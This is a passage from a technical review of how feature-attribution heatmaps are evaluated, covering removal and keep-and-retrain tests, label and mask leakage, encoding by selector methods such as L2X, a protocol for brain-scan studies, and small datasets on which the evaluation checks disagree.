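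An earlier result by Hooker and colleagues supports this argument. When they squared the scores of the three basic methods, which removes the signs, the methods went from worse than random pixels to slightly better, but the gain was small compared with that of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Negative scores therefore seem to explain why the basic methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better.

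### Keeping and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-scoring features instead of removing them. They propose three versions:

- Keep and retrain (KEAR) trains a new network from scratch on the kept features.
- Keep and fine-tune (KAFT) continues the training of the original network, using 20% of the training images.
- KAFT-C also starts from the original network but adjusts only its last layer, using 10% of the training images. With a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training rounds, it takes about a hundredth of the computation of KEAR.

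They first compared three attribution methods on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10 and STL-10). The table shows the accuracy in per cent with 90% of the pixels hidden. A good heatmap should give a low accuracy in the rows for the lowest 10%, the pixels that ROAR leaves, and a high accuracy in the other rows.

| Images | Pixels left, and training | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
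|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lowest 10%, new network | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Highest 10%, new network | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| MNIST | Highest 10%, last layer only | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lowest 10%, new network | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest 10%, new network | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Highest 10%, last layer only | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
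| STL-10 | Lowest 10%, new network | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL-10 | Highest 10%, new network | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| STL-10 | Highest 10%, last layer only | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

With ROAR, every method does worse than choosing pixels at random, as Hooker and colleagues found. When Cai and colleagues keep the highest-scoring pixels, integrated gradients ranks first on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 with a new network, however, it leads SmoothGrad by only 0.4 points, with standard deviations of about 0.6 and 1.1, which is too small to show that it is better.

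For gradients and SmoothGrad, the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are at least as informative as the highest-ranked 10%. This makes sense because the sign of a gradient only shows whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the score, so a pixel at the bottom of the ranking can matter as much as one at the top. Ranking pixels by the signed values of plain gradients is therefore a poor way to find the important ones, whether researchers then keep or remove them.

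Adjusting only the last layer separates the methods more clearly and keeps the test closer to the original network, but it brings back some of the problem that retraining was meant to solve. Given a random tenth of each CIFAR-10 image, a new network reaches 63.3% accuracy, while one whose earlier layers stay fixed reaches only 19.1%. Both get the same information, so the difference must arise largely because the fixed layers can't process images with so many gaps. A heatmap may then do well partly because it leaves images that these layers can handle.

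Cai and colleagues also tried removing pixels by the magnitude of their scores, again adjusting only the last layer. This also removes pixels with large negative scores, which otherwise stay in the image. On MNIST, removing pixels by their integrated gradients scores lowered accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 32.9% for random removal. On CIFAR-10, none of the three methods lowered accuracy more than random removal at this level, perhaps because an accuracy of 19% left little room to fall.

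### The failure of integrated gradients on a Swin transformer

Cai and colleagues then used KAFT-C on two large networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet50, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer that processes an image in small windows. On complete photographs, ResNet50's accuracy was 76.1% and Swin's was 81.5%. The table shows their accuracies with only the highest-scoring 10% of the pixels.

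| Attribution method | ResNet50 | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradients | 13.1 | 7.4 |
| Gradient × input | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 18.1 | 27.3 |
| Expected gradients | 22.1 | 19.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.7 | 9.9 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 35.6 | 42.9 |

Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The smoothed version adds noise to the images along the path from the baseline to the photograph.

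Integrated gradients did well on ResNet50 but was hardly better than choosing pixels at random on Swin. One of two causes Cai and colleagues suggest is that the network's output may stay almost flat along most of the path, so the gradients there carry little information. They point out that integrated gradients did about as well in this case as gradient × input, which uses a single gradient.

The other is that the effects of two features can cancel out. They give the example

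f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)²

with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). On the straight path between these points, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so f and its gradient stay at zero and both features get a score of zero. Yet changing either feature alone would change the output. Noise moves the path off the straight line, which may be why the smoothed version did so much better.

Both explanations are plausible, but the formula is not clearly wrong. The Shapley values of the two features are also zero, because each feature raises the output by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second. Zero is too low if importance means the effect of one feature alone, but not if it means the feature's average contribution.

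### Judging the check by what theory predicts

Cai and colleagues support their check partly by how it ranks the explanation methods. Based on how the methods work, they expect integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients. The versions that keep features produced this order, but ROAR did not, which they treat as a sign of distortion.

This assumes that a method with better theoretical properties also finds the important pixels better, which is part of what the check is supposed to test. If researchers accept only checks that rank integrated gradients first, they can never discover that it works badly. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports a similar result: integrated gradients did poorly in its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, although the method satisfies mathematical conditions such as completeness (the scores add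 up to the change in output). The paper draws the opposite conclusion, that methods need practical tests as well as theory.

Cai and colleagues' response to the Swin result is closer to this second view. Integrated gradients again did badly, but they blamed the method rather than the check. They also show photographs in which the method gave high scores to uninformative areas, which is some separate evidence against it. Still, if the same kind of result can be blamed on the check in one case and on the method in another, agreement with theory is weak support for either conclusion.

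Integrated gradients also has an advantage in these tests. Its baseline is the same value that fills the hidden pixels, so a pixel that already has this value gets a score of zero. Plain gradients can give such a pixel a high score, even though keeping it adds nothing to the image. This matters most for MNIST, where much of each image is plain background, and it may partly explain why integrated gradients performed much better there. Cai and colleagues see the shared baseline as a strength because it defines what it means for a feature to be absent, but the ranking might change if the hidden pixels were filled with a different value.

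The argument about negative scores holds even if the expected ranking is wrong. A better way to validate the check is to use data in which the important features are known, as Hooker and colleagues did with their 16 features.

### A recent use on network traffic

Re-classification is simpler with tables. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) used it on four datasets of network traffic in which classifiers have to recognise attacks. They studied attribution methods that test a classifier on impossible inputs, such as a connection that doesn't use TCP but has settings that exist only in TCP. Their "protocol-aware" versions of these methods take such rules into account when choosing altered inputs or baselines.

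They averaged the size of each feature's scores over 5,000 examples and removed features until the performance of a small random forest fell noticeably. They then trained four new classifiers on the remaining features. Because they removed the same features from every example, they didn't need replacement values. The table shows the results for scores from a deep neural network and for two standard ways of reducing the number of features. The last column is the median change in F1 score, in percentage points, compared with using all the features.

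| Method | Features removed | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 80.6% | −0.69 |
| Chi-squared test | 80.6% | −0.87 |
| SHAP | 86.5% | −1.88 |
| SHAP, protocol-aware | 85.3% | −0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.5% | −2.25 |
| Integrated gradients, protocol-aware | 90.5% | −0.89 |
| LIME | 59.1% | −1.15 |
| LIME, protocol-aware | 84.3% | −4.27 |

The protocol-aware versions of SHAP and integrated gradients removed more features than the standard techniques for about the same loss in performance. However, El-Mahmoud and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features. The chi-squared test measures each feature's association with the label without using the neural network. Using it to remove four fifths of the features reduced performance by less than one point. These datasets evidently contain many redundant features, so it is hard to say how much the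 heatmaps helped keep the loss small.

The audit also measured how well each method's scores matched the neural network's response when the top features were replaced by their averages. For integrated gradients, the mean correlation was 0.57 for the ordinary version and 0.43 for the protocol-aware version, although the protocol-aware version chose better features for the new classifiers. The correlation is an imperfect measure because the network was not retrained and the altered inputs may have been unlike its training data. Even so, the features most useful to a new classifier need not be the ones the original network relied on most.

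## How can re-classification reward a wrong explanation?

Classification accuracy on the highlighted regions can be high even when the heatmap is wrong. Researchers may have chosen the regions using data from the same people they then test the accuracy on. The choice of regions may reveal the diagnosis, whatever the regions contain. Or the new classifier may use real signs of disease that the original classifier ignored.

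### Choosing regions with the test subjects

In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulate 5,000 features of pure noise for 50 samples in two equal groups. Because the features are unrelated to the groups, any classifier's true error is 50%. They select the 100 features that correlate best with the group across all 50 samples. They then estimate the error of a simple classifier by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on most of the samples and testing on the rest. The estimated error is about 3%.

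Among 5,000 noise features, some will correlate with the groups by chance. With 50 samples, the 100 most correlated features have correlations of about 0.35 with the group, or a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations between the group averages. A classifier that adds up these 100 features separates the groups by about 0.75 × √100 = 7.5 standard deviations. Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem, because the samples held back in each round were already used to select the features. The chance differences also appear in those samples, but they disappear in new ones.

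Larger samples reduce the problem only slowly, because chance correlations shrink with the square root of the sample size. With 500 samples, the gap would still be about 2.2 standard deviations, enough to classify pure noise with an apparent accuracy of about 86%.

This is circular selection, and it has affected published research. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined reports that a few genes could classify tumours almost without error. When they repeated the gene selection within each round of cross-validation, the error was no longer zero. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, surveyed 134 functional MRI papers from leading journals and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them. The distortion can be small when the real effect is large, so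 a circular analysis doesn't necessarily make a paper's conclusions wrong.

In re-classification, the mistake is easy to overlook because the second classifier may be tested on people it was not trained on. Suppose researchers train the first network on everyone, average the heatmaps, and keep the highest-scoring regions before dividing the people into training and test groups. The first network has adapted to chance differences among all these people, and a correct heatmap will mark where it found them. The second classifier then finds the same differences in its test group. Trying several region sizes and reporting the one with the best test accuracy can cause a milder version of the problem.

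Researchers can guard against this by keeping the test group out of every step that uses a diagnosis, including training the first network, choosing the regions and deciding how many to keep. With cross-validation, they have to repeat all these steps in each round. They should also split the data by person rather than by scan, because collections such as ADNI contain several scans of the same person.

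To check the whole procedure, researchers can shuffle the diagnoses and rerun it from the beginning. The second accuracy should then be close to 50%. If it is clearly higher over repeated shuffles, the diagnoses of the test group have influenced the choice of regions.

### Computing the heatmap for the true diagnosis

When each person has an individual mask, researchers also need heatmaps for the test group. Using them is not circular in itself if the network has never seen these people. But most attribution methods explain the score of one class, which the researcher has to choose. A researcher who chooses each person's true diagnosis passes it on to the second classifier through the mask.

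Re-classification can reach a high accuracy on pure noise if the heatmaps explain the true diagnosis. Suppose each image has ten pixels with random positive and negative values, and the diagnoses are random too. The first network adds up the pixels and classifies images with a high sum as "patient". A pixel with value x then gets the score x in a heatmap for "patient" and −x in a heatmap for "healthy". If researchers make the heatmap for each person's true diagnosis and keep the three highest-scoring pixels, they keep the three brightest pixels of every patient and the three darkest of every healthy person. A new classifier can then separate the groups almost perfectly, even in people neither classifier was trained on.

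In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage. They tested up to seven common attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, on heart traces, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge summaries. They gave an evaluator network only the features each method scored highest and measured the probability it assigned to the correct label. On all three datasets, and for many of the methods, that probability was higher than when the evaluator had all the features.

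In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge summary includes the phrase "denies chest pain". If the heatmap explains "will return", the word "denies" gets a low score because it counts against that outcome. When the word is removed, the summary reads as if the patient has chest pain, and the chance of return appears to rise to 80%.

An imperfect evaluator might also do better on small subsets for reasons other than leakage. Jethani and colleagues could gauge this with their methods SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which measure how a feature changes the probabilities of all classes without receiving the true label. Each exceeded the result for the complete input on only one dataset, and only slightly. Leakage therefore probably explains most of the larger excess in the other methods.

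They also prove that a mask computed without the true label can't, on average, make the label more predictable than the complete input does. The proof applies to an ideal classifier. A real classifier trained on data from few people may improve when researchers remove useless features, so higher accuracy on the highlighted regions than on the complete input is a reason to look for leakage but doesn't prove it.

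Explaining the predicted class instead of the true one removes label leakage, since the prediction depends only on the input. It can still make the prediction look too certain, because the heatmap omits evidence against the predicted class. In the ten-pixel example, the new classifier would be right about the diagnosis only half the time but would almost always recover the first network's prediction, so scoring the heatmap by agreement with those predictions would be badly misleading. Explaining the same class for everyone, such as "patient", avoids this one-sided selection.

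### When the position reveals the prediction

Suppose a network recognises Alzheimer's disease with 88% accuracy. A useless attribution method highlights the top left corner of the scan whenever the network predicts disease and the top right corner whenever it predicts health. Both corners are outside the head and completely black. Researchers keep the highlighted corner, fill the rest of the scan with grey and train a new classifier on these images. The new classifier learns that black on the left means disease and black on the right means health. It also reaches 88%, so the heatmaps pass the test even though they show nothing about the brain.

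Leakage can also make a good heatmap score badly in the removal test. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A correct heatmap marks the object. After researchers remove the object, a new classifier can still solve the task from the position of the gap, so the accuracy doesn't fall and the heatmap seems to have failed.

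#### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues split the information available to the new classifier into parts:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask, and x′ is the image after researchers have filled in the hidden pixels. I is mutual information, the measure that Orlenko and Moore used for genes. The left side determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The right side combines the information that the filled image adds once the mask is known, the information in the mask alone, and a correction, which is the information that the mask would still add once the filled image is known.

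The correction matters most. If the hidden pixels all have the same conspicuous value, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the mask adds nothing and the correction is zero. All the information in the mask then counts towards the score. Take the corner example with equally common groups and a first network that is always right. The pixels in the corners provide 0 bits and the mask provides 1 bit, which is enough to identify the group:

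0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit

If researchers could fill the hidden pixels so well that the mask was impossible to recover, the correction would rise to 1 bit and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the new classifier could only guess.

Rong and colleagues measured the leakage on real photographs from CIFAR-10. They computed masks with integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three variants of each, then trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With the best masks, it recognised the class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the complete photographs. A second small network could identify almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with the fixed value, so the correction must have been close to zero.

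The heatmaps could still be right. A mask that follows the outline of a horse reveals the class because the method has found the horse. But a high second accuracy on these images is weak evidence about the pixel values inside the mask. The keep-and-retrain tests of Cai and colleagues also select different pixels in each image, so a classifier trained on the masks alone would be a useful comparison. The same comparison would be useful for Rahman and colleagues' brain recordings, where the positions of the zeros can affect the correlations.

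#### A less visible filling

Rong and colleagues recommend replacing each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours gets a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones gets 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also hidden, a computer solves for all their values together. They also add a little random noise to make the filled areas harder to recognise.

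Different versions of the test agreed better with the new, less visible filling. With a fixed value as the filling, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of the eight attribution methods (a rank correlation of −0.01). The smoothed version of integrated gradients came last among the integrated-gradients methods in one test and first in the other. With the new filling, the rank correlation rose to 0.61 and this method came first in both tests.

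Retraining also made much less difference. The rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining in their own test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias). ROAD took 33 seconds for one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

These results suggest that leakage caused much of the disagreement, but two tests can agree and both give the wrong ranking. The filling works best when the gaps are scattered. If researchers hide everything in a brain scan except the hippocampus, filling the gap with averages of neighbouring voxels produces a large smooth area that a classifier could probably recognise.

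### Codes in the choice of features

Some attribution methods learn a code similar to the one in the corner example without anyone intending it. In *L2X* and *INVASE*, one network selects a few features of each input and another classifies the input from those features. Because the two networks are trained together, the first can learn to predict the class and encode it in which features it selects, and the second can learn to decode it.

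*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on handwritten digits. When L2X could select only one pixel per image, its second network recognised the digit with 96% accuracy. A single pixel can't contain that much information about a digit, but L2X can use the pixel's position to indicate which of the ten classes the digit belongs to.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which they hid each pixel with probability one half. The positions of the hidden pixels were random and contained no information about the digit, so training did not encourage the evaluator to learn a code. They then gave the evaluator the pixels each method had selected. In the table, BASE-X is a comparison method that trains its networks together, while REAL-X trains its classifying network on randomly masked images,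 as was done for EVAL-X.

| Method | Accuracy of its own classifier | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator performed close to chance on L2X's single pixels. A newly trained classifier would not have revealed the problem, because it could have learned the code from the training images.

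Chest X-rays gave a similar result. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, and X-rays with and without one were about equally common. L2X's own classifier reached 75%, but the evaluator reached only 54% on the same selections. Two radiologists compared the selections on 50 X-rays and nearly always ranked REAL-X first. Their judgement is useful because the diagnosis depends on the visible width and outline of the heart, although it has the same weakness as other comparisons with prior knowledge.

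#### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a formal condition. Let v be a set of features, a their values, and E a variable that equals 1 when the method selects exactly this set. The explanation encodes information about the label y if, for some of its selections,

P(y | values a, E = 1) ≠ P(y | values a)

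In other words, knowing that the method selected these features reveals something about the label that their values do not.

One example uses three coin tosses, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. In 90% of cases, the label equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. An attribution method highlights a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never highlights c.

A new classifier that sees the highlighted value and its position reaches 90% accuracy, the same as with all three tosses. Someone who knows only that a is 1, and not why the method selected it, would be right 90% of the time when c is 1 and 50% of the time when c is 0, or 70% on average. The other 20 points come from the position, which reveals c. The removal test doesn't detect that the heatmap omits c either. Without the highlighted toss, the other two contain no information about the label, so accuracy falls to 50% and the heatmap gets the best possible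 score. Puli and colleagues prove this for ROAR.

Training a classifier on the masks alone wouldn't expose this case. The mask reveals c, but c doesn't predict the label by itself, so the classifier would be right only half the time. The position helps predict the label only when combined with the highlighted value. Puli and colleagues compare c to troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal level makes heart images informative about a patient's risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A heatmap that marks only the relevant image leaves out the troponin level that made it relevant.

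#### The limits of an evaluator trained on random masks

EVAL-X does better than ROAR in the coin example because it gives the explanation a score of only 70%. But a heatmap that always highlights c, and therefore encodes nothing, would score lower, at 50%. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but one that encodes can still score higher than one that doesn't.

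The difference matters when researchers allow too few features to reach the highest score. Puli and colleagues tested this on images with two coloured patches and two photographs of animals, in which a colour determined which photograph decided the label. REAL-X, the method designed to avoid codes, could select only one patch. As in the coin example, it always selected the relevant photograph and never the colour.

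Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × information from the selection

The information from the selection measures how much E reveals about the label beyond the selected values. With a large enough α, every encoding explanation ranks below every non-encoding one. Puli and colleagues set α to 20, and in their tests every explanation they had built to encode ranked below the others. But estimating the penalty requires training more models, and a large α magnifies their errors. A low score on real scans could therefore reflect a poor estimate.

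Deliberate selection can also produce a high re-classification score for a wrong explanation. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) classified film reviews as positive or negative in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. To "explain" a prediction, they highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data. They took only the prediction from the first network and never examined how the network reached it. With 100 highlighted words, the evaluator was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the first network on complete reviews. With ten words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time.

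These words do contain evidence about the review, so an evaluator trained on random masks can recover the prediction from them. However, the selection is one-sided and doesn't show which words the network relied on. Training on random masks prevents the evaluator from learning a code such as "top left means disease", but it doesn't prevent a method from selecting only the evidence that suits the prediction.

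The simplest safeguard is to use one mask for everyone, patients and healthy people alike. Puli and colleagues point out that a mask that never changes can't encode anything, because E is then the same for every person. If researchers instead averaged the heatmaps within each diagnosis and gave each group its own mask, a person's mask would reveal their diagnosis perfectly.

### Information that the original network ignored

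A shared mask from the training group still doesn't guarantee a fair test. Suppose the original network relies on the hippocampus, but a faulty heatmap marks the ventricles. A new classifier can reach high accuracy from the ventricles because they are enlarged in patients, even though the heatmap is wrong about which region the original network uses.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) measured how accurately a new classifier can label images from only a few of their pixels. In each CIFAR-10 photograph, they repeatedly hid the pixel whose removal least reduced a network's confidence in its prediction, until 5% of the pixels remained (about 51 of 1,024). For comparison, they also made versions that kept a random 5%. The table shows the accuracy of one network design, ResNet20.

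| Pixels left | Original network | New network trained on such images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | – |
| Selected 5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Random 5% | 10.0% | 50.3% |

As Hooker and colleagues had found on ImageNet, new networks could learn to classify images from random pixels on which the original network did no better than chance. People recognised only 19.2% of the images from the selected pixels. Three other networks that Carter and colleagues had already trained on complete photographs were right only 26% to 29% of the time when given the pixels selected with one ResNet18 network. That ResNet18 network was right 94.8% of the time on the same pixels. Yet new networks of other designs reached about 94.9% after training on such pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, and that different networks rely on different patterns.

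The same numbers also fit mask leakage, because the selected pixels differed from image to image and depended on the first network's prediction. New ResNet20 networks reached 94.9% on pixels selected with ResNet18, compared with their usual 92.5% on complete photographs. New ResNet18 networks reached only 92.5% on pixels selected with ResNet20, compared with their usual 95.2%. In both cases, the accuracy was close to that of the network used for the selection, as one would expect if the new networks partly recovered its predictions from the choice of pixels. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class to avoid passing on the true label, but the choice of pixels can still encode the prediction.

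Their results on ImageNet are a reason not to reject a heatmap just because it looks wrong. The pixels that were enough for the network to predict "pizza" confidently were mostly on the plate and the table. If the network really used those pixels, a correct heatmap should highlight the plate and the table, and re-classification should reward it.

#### Keeping the test close to the original network

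Researchers can train the new classifier to predict the original network's output instead of the diagnosis, as AXE does. The original network's mistakes are especially informative, because if the new classifier sees only the highlighted regions and makes the same mistakes on new people, those regions probably contain the information that caused them. This test requires one mask shared by everyone, since masks that differ between people could encode the network's output and let the new classifier reproduce the mistakes that way. AXE's problem with redundant features also remains.

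A more direct approach is to test the original network on the masked scans, using a filling that isn't too different from its training images. Researchers can prepare a network for this by hiding random parts of the images during training. Carter and colleagues hid 20% of the pixels at random in both training and testing. ResNet20's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 91.0%, and on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs it rose from 69.4% to 75.5%. As with FunnyBirds, this doesn't help explain a network that is already trained.

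Using the original network doesn't rule out manipulation either. Hsia and colleagues added a program that recognised masked film reviews and changed the network's confidence only for those. Predictions for complete reviews stayed the same, but in a removal test, the score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65. LIME scored 0.38 without the manipulation. Such a program is unlikely to end up in a hospital's network by accident, but a company that wants its product to look explainable could build one.

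### A protocol

For a study that compares patients with healthy people, the following steps close off most of these routes:

1. Set aside a test group of people before training anything, and keep all scans of the same person together.
2. Train the first network and compute its heatmaps using only the training group. Average the heatmaps into one mask for patients and healthy people alike, and decide how large it should be without looking at the test group.
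3. Train a new classifier on the masked training scans and measure its accuracy once on the test group. Do the same with the first network's predictions as the labels, and report how the first network itself performs on the masked scans.
4. Move the pieces of the mask to random places in the brain, keeping their number, size and shape, and train a new classifier for each arrangement. With 100 arrangements, the highlighted regions should beat at least 95.
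5. If the disease can appear anywhere and each person needs an individual mask, explain the same class for everyone and fill the hidden parts as inconspicuously as possible. Train one classifier on the masks alone and another on randomly masked scans, and report both results. For the random comparison, give each person another person's mask, chosen without regard to diagnosis.
6. Shuffle the diagnoses and repeat the procedure from step 2 several times. The average accuracy should be close to 50% if the groups are equally large. This exposes circular selection and the use of true labels, but not a mask that encodes the first network's predictions, because a network trained on shuffled diagnoses has no useful predictions to encode.

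## Do the two checks agree when both are run on the same data?

The two checks can disagree even when researchers carry out both correctly. Three datasets small enough to work out by hand show where they disagree.

### Three small datasets

Each dataset has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a label y that is +1 or −1 equally often. Suppose training examples are unlimited and the heatmap marks the same features in every example. Together, these assumptions rule out circular selection and mask leakage.

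In an example with redundant features, both features equal the label (x₁ = x₂ = y), but the model uses only x₁. The mask contains both features, so a heatmap that marks only x₂ has a mass accuracy of 1. A new classifier trained on x₂ is always right. The heatmap therefore passes both checks, even though the model does not use x₂.

In an example with an interaction, the two features are independent random signs, and the label is their product (y = x₁x₂). The mask again contains both features. If a heatmap highlights only x₁, all of its importance is inside the mask, so its mass accuracy is 1. But x₁ alone is unrelated to the label, so a new classifier trained on it performs at chance, while one trained on both features is always right.

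In the suppressor example, x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, where the noise d has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only x₁ belongs in the mask. The best model subtracts x₂ from x₁, which leaves exactly y. A heatmap that marks only x₁ has a mass accuracy of 1, but a classifier given only x₁ is wrong whenever the noise changes the sign of x₁, so its accuracy is about 84%. A heatmap that marks both features equally has a mass accuracy of ½, but re-classification reaches 100% accuracy. The two checks therefore rank these heatmaps in opposite orders.

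The table also shows the accuracy of a new classifier after researchers remove the highlighted features, and lower accuracy is evidence of a better heatmap.

| Dataset | Highlighted | Mass accuracy | Accuracy, highlighted features only | Accuracy, highlighted features removed | Marks exactly what the model uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | x₁ | 1 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Redundant | x₂ | 1 | 100% | 100% | No |
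| Redundant | Both | 1 | 100% | 50% | No |
| Interaction | x₁ | 1 | 50% | 50% | No |
| Interaction | Both | 1 | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| Suppressor | x₁ | 1 | 84% | 50% | No |
| Suppressor | Both | ½ | 100% | 50% | Yes |

None of the three scores matches the last column. Re-classification comes closest, since it gives the correct heatmap the best score in the second and third datasets, but it can't distinguish between the three heatmaps in the first.

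Scoring heatmaps by their cross-correlation with the mask instead would penalize omissions. This would fix the problem in the interaction data, where the heatmap that marks only x₁ would score 0.71 and the one that marks both variables would score 1. But the scores would be the same in the redundant data, where the heatmap that marks only x₁ is the correct one.

How much the two checks disagree on the suppressor data depends on the noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a classifier that uses only x₁ is 98% accurate, and re-classification hardly distinguishes the two heatmaps. At a standard deviation of 2, the classifier's accuracy drops to 69%. The mass accuracies are 1 and ½ in both cases.

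Keeping and removing features can also lead to different verdicts. Sarpong and Commey call keeping the "dual" of removing and expect a faithful heatmap to do well in both tests. But in the interaction data, the heatmap that marks only x₁ gets the worst possible result when researchers keep x₁ and the best possible when they remove it. On real data, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports the same inconsistency that Rong and colleagues found between removing the most important features first and removing the least important first, which amounts to keeping the highlighted ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds such reversals among several common measures of faithfulness and concludes that the choice between them is not neutral.

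### Removal scores and true Shapley values on the same tables

XAI-Bench is a collection of simulated tables on which researchers can compute something close to both checks. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who made the blob images. One of its scores is the correlation between a heatmap and the trained model's true Shapley values, which depend on the model's average output when only some of the features are known, for every combination of features. Researchers can calculate these averages because they know the distribution of the simulated data, whereas with real data they can only estimate them. Another score is a version of ROAR.

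The table shows both scores for two of the datasets, and higher scores are better. The first dataset is artificial. It has five features, each pair correlated at 0.5, and its label is a sum of curved functions of four of them. The second imitates a real dataset of wines. Its 11 features have the same correlations as the wines' measured properties, and its labels come from a model fitted to the real ratings. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on the first dataset and a decision tree on the second.

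| Method | Artificial data: Shapley | Artificial data: removal | Wine: Shapley | Wine: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| MAPLE | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| L2X | −0.01 | 0.37 | −0.11 | 0.66 |
| breakDown | −0.13 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.63 |

SHAPR is a version of SHAP for correlated features, MAPLE fits a simple model to similar training examples, and breakDown adds features one at a time, starting with those that change the output most. L2X had only 1,000 training examples, while its inventors used a million, so its poor results are unsurprising.

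On the artificial data, the two scores rank the methods in the same order, apart from a tie between LIME and MAPLE. This match is partly luck, because the removal scores have standard deviations of about 0.05, which is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring methods. On the wine data, SHAPR ranks first on one score and last on the other, where it does clearly worse than random scores. The rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.1 on this dataset, but about 0.8 without SHAPR. It is also about 0.8 on a third dataset, which imitates forest fire records and for which Liu and colleagues report no SHAPR result. Both scores separate SHAP, LIME and MAPLE from random scores on all three datasets, but they rank different methods first on the wine and forest fire data.

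SHAPR's first place by Shapley values is expected, because it is designed to estimate them. The way Liu and colleagues calculate these values may also help explain its last place by removal. They average the model's output over values of the unknown features that fit the known ones, which gives importance to any feature correlated with one the model uses. In the redundant dataset above, x₁ and x₂ would each get half of the importance, although the model uses only x₁. Treating the unknown features as independent of the known ones would give all the importance to x₁. Liu and colleagues recommend the first calculation to researchers who want to be "true to the data" and the second to those who want to be "true to the model".

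If the decision tree uses only some of the correlated wine properties, SHAPR may rank unused ones highly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the artificial dataset's features were also correlated, and SHAPR did best there.

Correlated features also cause problems for the removal score. Liu and colleagues replace a removed feature with its expected value given the remaining ones, which changes nothing if another feature is an exact copy, as in the three-pixel example. They warn that retraining may give inaccurate results when features are highly correlated. In their main text, the score is the area under a curve of the retrained model's performance, but the formula in their appendix counts how often the change in output grows from one step to the next. This formula measures the order of the changes rather than the loss of accuracy, so its results are hard to compare with other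 ROAR results.

Lee and colleagues object that XAI-Bench, too, takes its ground truth from the data rather than from the trained model. The objection is weaker for XAI-Bench than for an ordinary mask, because the formula for the Shapley values uses the trained model's outputs.

### Training tasks with a known source

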